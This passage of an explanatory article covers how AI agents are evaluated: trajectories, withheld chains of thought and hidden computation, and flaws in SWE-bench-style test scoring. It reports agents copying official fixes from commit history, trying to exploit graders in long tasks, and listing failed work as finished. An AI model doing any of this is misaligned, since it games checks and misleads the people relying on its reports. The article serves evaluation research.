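# Evaluating AI agents whose work is internal reasoning

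## What an agent does and what an evaluator can see

An AI agent is a language model that reads, reasons and calls tools in a loop until a task ends. A tool call is a request, written in a fixed format, for another program to do something, such as open a file, run a test or look up a booking. The model reads the result as text before choosing its next step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, gather research and operate ordinary desktop programs. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and scoring how it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare agents.

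Benchmarks mostly score results that a program can check. For example, a coding agent gets a bug report, changes the code, and passes if the software's tests then succeed. This works well when the agent's contribution is the change itself. Other agents contribute reasoning, such as advice, a diagnosis, a review, a proof, or a conclusion that nothing needs doing. A score based on the end result can leave out this work or credit it to whichever agent typed the fix. Whether evaluators can do better depends first on what they can observe.

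### The record of a run

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt at a task a trial. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits, so any score measures the model and scaffold together. The trajectory is the full record of a trial, showing in order what the agent observed, what it wrote as reasoning, and what it did. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working something out, before or between its actions. Deliberation is a broader term for whatever the agent computes in order to choose, whether or not it writes any of it down.

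With o for an observation, r for a piece of written reasoning and a for an action, a trajectory of n steps looks like this:

(o₁, r₁, a₁), (o₂, r₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, rₙ, aₙ)

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation, but puts each tool's reply under the step that called the tool. In an example from *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's documentation for programmers, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model has one tool for the date and another for the weather.

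| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question | Tomorrow's date has to come first | Call the date tool |
| 2 | 19 April 2026 | Tomorrow is 20 April | Call the weather tool for Hangzhou, 20 April |
| 3 | Cloudy, 7 to 13 °C | The result is in and can go to the user | Give the forecast |
| *Outcome score uses* | nothing | nothing | only the final result |
| *Process score can use* | all of it | all of it | all of it |

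An outcome score depends only on the final state the agent leaves, which here is the forecast, while a process score depends on the trajectory, including the reasoning trace. In this toy example, DeepSeek's weather tool is a stand-in that returns the same forecast for every city and date. An agent that guessed the wrong day would therefore report the same weather and could earn the same outcome score, and the mistake would be visible only in step 2.

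One great strength of outcome scores is that an agent cannot pass merely by claiming success. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. But a check covers only what its author foresaw. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution.

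The choice of grader is separate from the choice of what to grade. The grader can be a program, a human expert or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. A program can check parts of a trajectory, such as whether the agent ran the tests before it stopped, and a model judge can grade an end product like a research report. Model judges can grade open-ended work that simple checks can't, but their verdicts vary from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

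A process score can also be computed without the reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues use a model judge to identify the tool results that the final answer needed, and they define efficiency as that number divided by the total number of tool results the agent collected. The weather agent scores 2/2. If it had also looked up Guangzhou unnecessarily, it would score 2/3. Their hallucination score does require the trace, because the judge checks whether earlier tool results support each written thought.

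Testing can show how far to trust such a judge. On trajectories with known flaws, GPT-4.1 judged the efficiency of steps correctly 81% of the time when it read the whole record, and 94% of the time when it got the tool calls and results in an organised list. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 56% to 70%. These results are encouraging for a strong judge, but the researchers had planted the flaws, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than an inserted extra step.

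### Three things that go by the name of internal reasoning

The table has a reasoning column because DeepSeek's interface returns the chain of thought as ordinary text, in a field beside the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, also gets everything it writes. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains what to do with that text for OpenAI's own open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer it. This reasoning is internal only in the mildest sense, because the evaluator can see it. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes chain of thought as usually, but not always, legible to humans.

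A second sense covers text that the model writes and the developer withholds. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The reasoning field is empty by default on the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. They receive the full text only as an encrypted string, which they send back unread so that the model can continue where it left off. A request to include the model's internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

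OpenAI and Google, the other two large American developers, do much the same. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes an opt-in summary, encrypted reasoning items and a count of reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Google's *Gemini thinking* describes optional summaries, an encrypted signature and a token count for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, which return only the final output by default.

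So an outside evaluator of these models can learn how much the model wrote and read a summary of it. The summary is a poor basis for scoring individual steps, because the evaluator can't tell if it omits a bad inference or tidies it up. People inside the company can have better evidence about the same run. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought, among the measures that protect its internal use of the model.

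Some computation never becomes text. To produce one token, a language model passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves only upwards through the stack, and it can return to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it back. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for process scores on this limit. It defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. A single pass has a fixed depth, so it cannot continue such a search for as long as a hard problem may need. A model that writes out its steps can continue the search, because it can read them and build on them. The paper therefore recommends scoring the written steps, which is possible only if the evaluator has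 access to them.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as the longest chain of simple operations that must happen one after another between two points a human can read. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Each operation takes at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two steps, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound, whereas writing one more token lets the model run another full pass.

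The figure is an upper limit on how much thinking could happen out of sight, and is little help in estimating how much useful thinking happens there. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a small experiment from December 2025, gives some evidence of useful hidden thinking. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics problems, first requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning, then adding meaningless filler, such as a run of numbers, before the answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. The filler carries no information about the problem, so the gain must come from computation that the model did not write down. Opus 4.5 is now an old model and the size of the effect may well have changed, but the result shows that a reasoning trace can leave out computation that improves the model's answers.

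An agent's architecture could widen the gap between what it does and what an evaluator can see. With L layers, T tokens and activations of width D, the depth of a standard transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). In a network with recurrent blocks, which carry information from token to token without writing it out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find growth in proportion to (L + T) log D, so longer texts allow longer chains of unwritten steps. Rumours about GPT-6 Astra concern a related design, the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses these rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

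Their measure also depends on which points somebody can read, so it changes when text is withheld from a reader. OpenAI puts the reasoning for a single response at anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A developer who reads all of them can inspect the reasoning at every token, while an outsider sees only the prompt, the tool calls and the answer. If a model of Gemma's depth wrote 10,000 hidden tokens between two of those visible points, the outsider could be missing a chain of up to about 117 million operations. Outsiders therefore have difficulty telling withheld text from computation that was never written down. Evaluators who can read the text still have to determine how faithful it is, meaning the degree to which it reports the considerations that produced the action.

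### Agents whose work is thinking

These limits would matter less if every agent left its work in a file. Several useful kinds do not.

- An advisor guides another agent, the executor, which does the acting. With Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, for instance, a stronger model can tell a cheaper one how to shut down a Go program without losing unfinished work.
- A diagnostician finds a fault without fixing it. A code sample in OpenAI's guide first asks the model to inspect a repository and identify the likely bug, and asks for the patch only in a second call. After the first call the diagnosis exists and the files are unchanged.
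- A reviewer judges somebody else's change. Suppose a login system lets people in when the password is empty, and also when it is null, meaning that no value arrived at all. A programmer submits a patch for the empty case. The reviewer's contribution is to notice the null one.
- A prover shows that something holds in every case. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers by repeated division: 1071 and 462 leave a remainder of 147, then 21, then 0, so the answer is 21. Running it settles one pair. A prover shows that it stops for every pair, because each remainder is smaller than the last and none is negative.
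- Some agents rightly leave the code alone. A user complains that a function returns a time one hour out. The agent finds that the function returns universal time, exactly as its manual promises, and that the user's own display forgot to convert it. It explains this and edits nothing.

The prover is the easiest to score by outcome, since a program can check a proof in a suitable formal language. The agent that leaves the code alone is the hardest, because its final state is identical to that of an agent that crashed on startup. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". If every task in a benchmark calls for an edit, developers who tune their agents on it will get agents that edit even when no edit is needed.

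### One fix, two agents

A login test fails whenever the server has run for an hour. Agent B reads the code and tells agent A that the retry path never refreshes an expired token. Agent A opens the file, adds the missing call, and the tests pass. The benchmark records one solved task for A and counts B as part of A's scaffold.

The files would look the same if A had been about to find the fault unaided, or if B had blamed the database and A had ignored B, so test results cannot distinguish these cases. The trajectory rules out the second case because it includes B's message, which names the right fault, but it does not show whether A needed that message to find the fault.

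A good measure of B would therefore have to compare A's performance on the same task with and without B's message, with everything else held fixed. It would also need many trials. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row in about 42% of cases, so three straight passes with B's help are weak evidence that B helped.

Even that comparison would sometimes be unfair to B. If B's diagnosis is right but A mistypes the call, the tests fail even though B did its work well. To credit B correctly, an evaluator has to check the diagnosis itself against a fault whose cause is already known. This check also guards against rewarding a confident, well-written diagnosis that is wrong. The evaluation would also have to include tasks where the right advice is to change nothing, and weigh B's help against its price, since customers pay for reasoning tokens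 whether or not they can read them.

An evaluation would have to rely on whatever the evaluator receives, which may be very little. When Claude Opus 5.5 is the advisor, Anthropic encrypts even the advice, so the executor can read it but the customer cannot. An outside evaluator can therefore judge that advisor only by the executor's behaviour.

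## How software test suites score coding agents, and how often the score is wrong

An evaluator who can judge an executor only by its behaviour usually uses software tests. A test is a short program that runs some code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests take few resources to run, so most coding benchmarks use them as graders, but they misgrade code more often than you would expect from the published scores.

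### From a bug report to a score

The standard design comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the website where many open-source developers keep their code. A GitHub user who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code and often includes new tests. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that settled it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the scoring:

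1. The evaluator restores the repository, meaning the project's files, to its state before the fix.
2. The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue. It does not see the tests or the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch.
3. The agent edits the files.
4. The evaluator runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that nothing else broke.
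5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

Suppose a library has a function that converts durations into seconds. Someone files an issue reporting that the function returns 3,600 for "1h30m" because it ignores everything after the hours. Three hidden target tests check "1h30m", "2h15m" and "1h30m10s", and 40 older tests cover the rest of the library.

| What the agent does | Target tests passed | Regression tests passed | Score |
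|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| Adds the minutes, forgets the seconds | 2 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| Adds both, breaks a date function | 3 of 3 | 39 of 40 | 0 |
| Adds both, breaks nothing | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 |

The agent that forgot the seconds passes 42 of 43 tests and gets the same score as the agent that did nothing. This all-or-nothing rule is defensible, because a function that still gets some durations wrong will soon lead to another bug report. But it discards a lot of information. *SWE-Residual* (2026) examines workspaces that one agent left unfinished and another has to take over. Of 165 such workspaces from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, 88 had only one to three tests still failing. That doesn't mean the first agent had nearly finished, since some of the passing tests were already passing before it started.

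*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to discover bugs in interactive software, reports results on regression tests and target tests separately for 15 agents. Pass rates on the regression tests are between 97.5% and 100%, while the best agent passes the target tests on 59% of tasks. Nearly all the difference between agents on that benchmark therefore comes from the target tests, so mistakes in those tests distort the scores most.

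### Repeated attempts and sampling error

The resolve rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by the number of tasks, so an agent that resolves 400 of 500 has a resolve rate of 80%. The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is why evaluators also use two measures of repeated attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given task in one attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds

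pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed

Anthropic's figure of 42% is a pass^3, the chance that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt succeeds three times in a row. The same agent's pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts, is 98%. In practice the success rate per attempt is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs with c successes. The estimates are 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, four runs with three successes give six pairs of runs. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Three of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

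A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks, and the averages can distinguish agents that score the same on single attempts. For example, suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first agent has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, while the second stays at 50% on both. Pass@k suits a user who can check several attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a user who has to rely on each attempt.

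Current agents are often erratic on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven frontier models five times on each of 100 tasks. On 80 of them, no model earned full credit on all five runs.

The choice of tasks also adds random error to the score. If a benchmark's n tasks are a random sample of the work that interests the evaluator, the standard error of a resolve rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 tasks and a rate of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

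When two agents are tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 2.5 points, so a gap under 5 points is weak evidence that either is better. Testing both on the same 500 tasks reduces the standard error, because the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose agent A solves 30 tasks that agent B fails, and B solves 20 that A fails. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points, with a standard error of √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 500), or 1.4 points, so chance would produce a lead that large fairly often.

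Gaps this small are common on leaderboards. An early table on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on 730 tasks, a difference of about seven tasks. Pigott found no statistically significant gap between Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, even with five runs each. More runs average out the luck of single attempts, but they don't make 100 tasks more representative of software in general.

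The standard error also leaves out variation from the scaffold, the software around the model. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that upgrading the scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026 significantly improved the performance of the same models. A gap between the scores two companies announce may therefore come from their scaffolds.

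### What Verified and Pro were meant to repair

When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. The models were weak, but many of the tasks were also unfair. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The agent saw only the user's question, so it had almost no chance of matching that wording.

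OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a severe problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The team discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total and assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the rest.

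GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has an easier mix of tasks, and reviewers estimated that fewer than 10% of them would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. The easier mix may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid small tasks and to reduce contamination, which happens when benchmark tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. They collected 1,865 tasks from private commercial code and from copyleft projects, whose licences require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Using copyleft code was meant to discourage companies from training on it. Deng and colleagues chose work that might take a professional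 hours or days, and added context to the task descriptions so that a solver would have enough information. The models they tested at launch scored below 45%.

Only part of SWE-Bench Pro is public, and most published scores refer to that part. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas Verified has only Python.

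### Correct fixes that fail

A false failure is a correct solution that the tests reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a search for false failures in the 138 Verified tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

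The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If an agent produces correct diagrams using a function with a different name, the test file will crash at the import.

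OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, of tests that are too wide, meaning they check for more than the task describes. A single pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the SWE-bench task describes only the last of them. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and tasks outside the audit may also have flaws. A solver who knew only the issue and the code would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left very little room to measure real progress.

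OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro. Five months later it published OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the top score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

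- Investigator agents ran the tests, inspected the repositories and studied the failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final call. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task, and formed a view from the description, tests and gold patch before they saw the agents' analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

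OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were flawed and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases, which is decent for such a subjective task. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws the filter missed would make the true share higher.

Some of the flaws were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

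Verified and Pro share this weakness because the tests in both come from real pull requests. Developers write such tests to check a specific change, often after a long discussion of how it should work. They have no reason to make the tests accept other solutions to the same problem.

### Wrong fixes that pass

A false pass is the opposite error, in which the tests accept work that is wrong or incomplete, or that the agent didn't do. The simplest cause is low coverage. If the three duration tests had all used hours and minutes, the agent that forgot the seconds would have scored 1. In the Pro audit, the human reviewers judged low coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline. The gap matters to anyone who plans to have agents audit benchmarks, because a missing test is harder to notice than a failing one.

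Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, also audited Pro's graders and reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. Its figures deserve some caution because it promotes a rival benchmark, but the OpenAI audit makes them plausible.

Errors in the two directions don't cancel out. Let s be the share of tasks an agent truly solves, f the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and g the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Then:

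measured score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

Suppose f is 25% and g is 8%, which is one way to read Datacurve's figures. An agent that truly solves 60% of tasks would score 48%, and one that solves 80% would score 62%, so a real difference of 20 points would shrink to about 13. Likewise, if an advisor's guidance raised an executor's true solve rate from 60% to 80%, the measured gain would be about a third smaller than the real one.

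On these assumptions, even a perfect agent would score only 75%. OpenAI's audit implies a similar ceiling. The engineers found flaws in about a quarter of the set, not counting tasks where low coverage was the main problem, and most of those flaws can make correct solutions fail. Yet the top score was 80.3%. An agent can pass some flawed tests by following the project's naming habits or guessing well, but part of that score probably came from agents that had information beyond the task description.

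An agent can inflate its score by copying the solution. A code repository usually includes its history, and if an evaluator forgets to remove the later part, the agent can find the official fix there. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching this history for later versions of the code. It also cites a Scale AI test in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%, because the models had been looking up the answers.

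For measurement purposes, NIST counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. This is sensible for scoring, because a copied fix passes the tests legitimately but doesn't show whether the agent could have written it. Copying also puts agents that do the work themselves at a disadvantage.

Copying seems to have affected rankings. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 after it found models taking solutions from the commit history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. The switch raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76, past an Anthropic agent at 73. This is consistent with rivals having copied more, though Pro's strict tests may have lowered Codex's score for reasons unrelated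 to copying.

Longer tasks give agents more time to find ways to pass without doing the work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs. These attempts may not have succeeded, because its designers had reviewed the tests adversarially and added several layers of checks. More attempts would presumably succeed on a benchmark without such checks.

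### Tasks the model has seen before

Contamination reduces a score's construct validity, the degree to which the score reflects the ability it is said to measure, even when the tests work perfectly. The tests rightly accept the agent's patch because it is correct, but the model remembered the fix.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. The test result alone looked like skill, so an outside evaluator, who gets at most a summary of the chain of thought, could easily have missed the contamination.

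To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each Verified task. It found strong examples in all three. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short snippet of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given some away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strong examples for leaks and then reviewed the published ones by hand.

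A model's ability to recite a fix doesn't prove that memory raises its score. A better test is to disguise the tasks and see whether performance falls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug to look different but behave the same. For the last two changes, they ran the test suite to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

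Pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming caused the largest drop. To test whether unfamiliar names make any task harder, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks that had appeared after the models' release. Pass@1 held steady on those tasks, though the agents needed more steps. Memory is therefore the best explanation for most of the drop on Verified. The four models were GPT-5.1 and three smaller ones, and the size of the effect could be quite different in today's strongest models.

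When OpenAI first recommended Pro, it had found some contamination in the benchmark, but the cases were rarer and no model could recite a complete fix. Pro's public tasks have been online since 2025, however, and its protection against contamination has weakened. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both have footnotes about memorisation next to their Pro scores.

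### Passing the tests and finishing the job

A patch can pass fair tests without any copying and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, the developers who decide what code goes in. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked four active maintainers of three projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers could accept each one or request changes, and they weren't told whether a person or an AI had written it.

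METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejections concerned style and project standards, which the tests were not designed to check. Others were strictly false passes, because the change broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem.

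METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no instructions about what a maintainer expects, whereas a human developer would normally get feedback and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may well write code that maintainers like better. METR also found hints that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but not when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

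One of METR's findings seems to contradict OpenAI's. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one in only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, on tasks that a model often failed. METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge particular failed patches, so they would not count a patch that failed an unfair test if it was also badly written.

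Test scores can also mislead because the tasks leave out part of a developer's job. SWE-bench gives the agent a written issue, while a working developer has to find out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, settle contradictions, write the code and test it. Hidden tests then grade the result.

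The two leading models passed about 63% of the target tests and completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the details:

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

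The all-or-nothing rule explains part of this contrast, because it is much harsher on a large assignment than on a small fix, and the reference solutions here add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time would complete the whole job only 35% of the time. The 8% reasonably estimates how often a manager could hand over the assignment without following up, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did.

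Providing the full requirements at the start raised the share of target tests passed by about 16 points for GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, but neither model completed any more assignments. Asking questions was therefore only part of the problem, and the researchers had to read the trajectories to find the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It often failed to return to a colleague who had asked it to wait (153 of 450 cases, according to KIberblick). In 56% of the failures that the researchers could trace to a requirement, it knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly.

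The agent's own reports were also unreliable, since 31% of the requirements it listed as finished failed their tests. A language model played the agent's colleagues in this company. Real colleagues might have followed up with the agent or volunteered information, so the exact percentages may not carry over to an office. But the analysis distinguishes an agent that never asked from one that asked and forgot the answer, while both would score zero on a test.

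Other results from November 2026 fit the pattern. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% on a set of payment integrations from the company Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests on their own and 51% in chains.

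The drop in Gupta's chains came from mistakes the agents didn't notice. Agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, and the next request then started from broken code and failed about twice as often. When asked whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong and letting it try a repair raised completion in chains to 59%. A benchmark that scores each task separately on clean human code can't measure this weakness, however good its tests are.

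### What has replaced Pro

When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, it named no successor but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. DeepSWE, the most prominent of these, has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. Epoch AI explains that each task is written from scratch and its solution is never submitted to the project, so there is no official fix for a model to remember or look up. DeepSWE also uses handwritten graders that check what the program does, not how the agent built it. That rule should exclude a test like pylint's, which depends on the name of a function.

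The agents work without internet access, and each one attempts the full set four times. The tasks are also larger than Pro's, with an average reference solution of 668 lines of code compared with 120, according to Datacurve. A conference summary from AI Engineer says that DeepSWE usually takes only one task from each project, whereas Pro draws a much larger set of tasks from about forty projects. Knowing one project well therefore helps a model little on DeepSWE.

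ExpertCrowd-SWE tests its graders more thoroughly. Practising engineers write the requests, and before release the benchmark's makers check that the reference solution scores 1 and an untouched repository scores 0. To check directly for false failures and false passes, nearly half of the tasks also have control patches that the grader must classify correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy half-solutions and deliberate attempts to fool it. The graders award partial credit, but they also set mandatory conditions to catch flaws that no maintainer would accept. Pigott has published 24 of the 100 tasks and keeps the rest private.

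Some designers judge quality as well as running tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes two benchmarks, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, that combine tests with written criteria for qualities such as maintainability, which was one of METR's complaints. The paper's own system builds tasks from recordings of developers working with agents. It improves the tests by running them on mutants, which are copies of the program with deliberate errors. If a mutant passes, the tests have a gap. The system also has a solver attempt the task without seeing the answer, which can expose tests that are too strict.

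Better tasks cost more to make, so the new benchmarks are small. With 113 tasks and a resolve rate of 80%, the standard error of a single run is 3.8 points, about twice that of Verified. Outsiders also cannot audit tasks that are kept private. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail that covers how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's Pro audit would not fully meet that standard, because OpenAI did not release its verdict on each task. The private benchmarks that now appear in launch announcements would also fall short.

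The small size of these benchmarks is a particular problem when measuring an advisor. Suppose an executor attempts each DeepSWE task once with advice and once without, and the result changes on a fifth of the tasks, whether through help, harm or luck. If the advised runs score 5 points higher, the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points, so the advisor may have helped, but one pass through the benchmark is not enough to establish it.

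## Can outcomes alone be the measure? The argument and its premises

Resolve rates may be a poor measure of how well an agent thinks, even though larger benchmarks with better tests would make them more accurate. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, and in the 1950s they developed a way to investigate it.

### What a score is a score of

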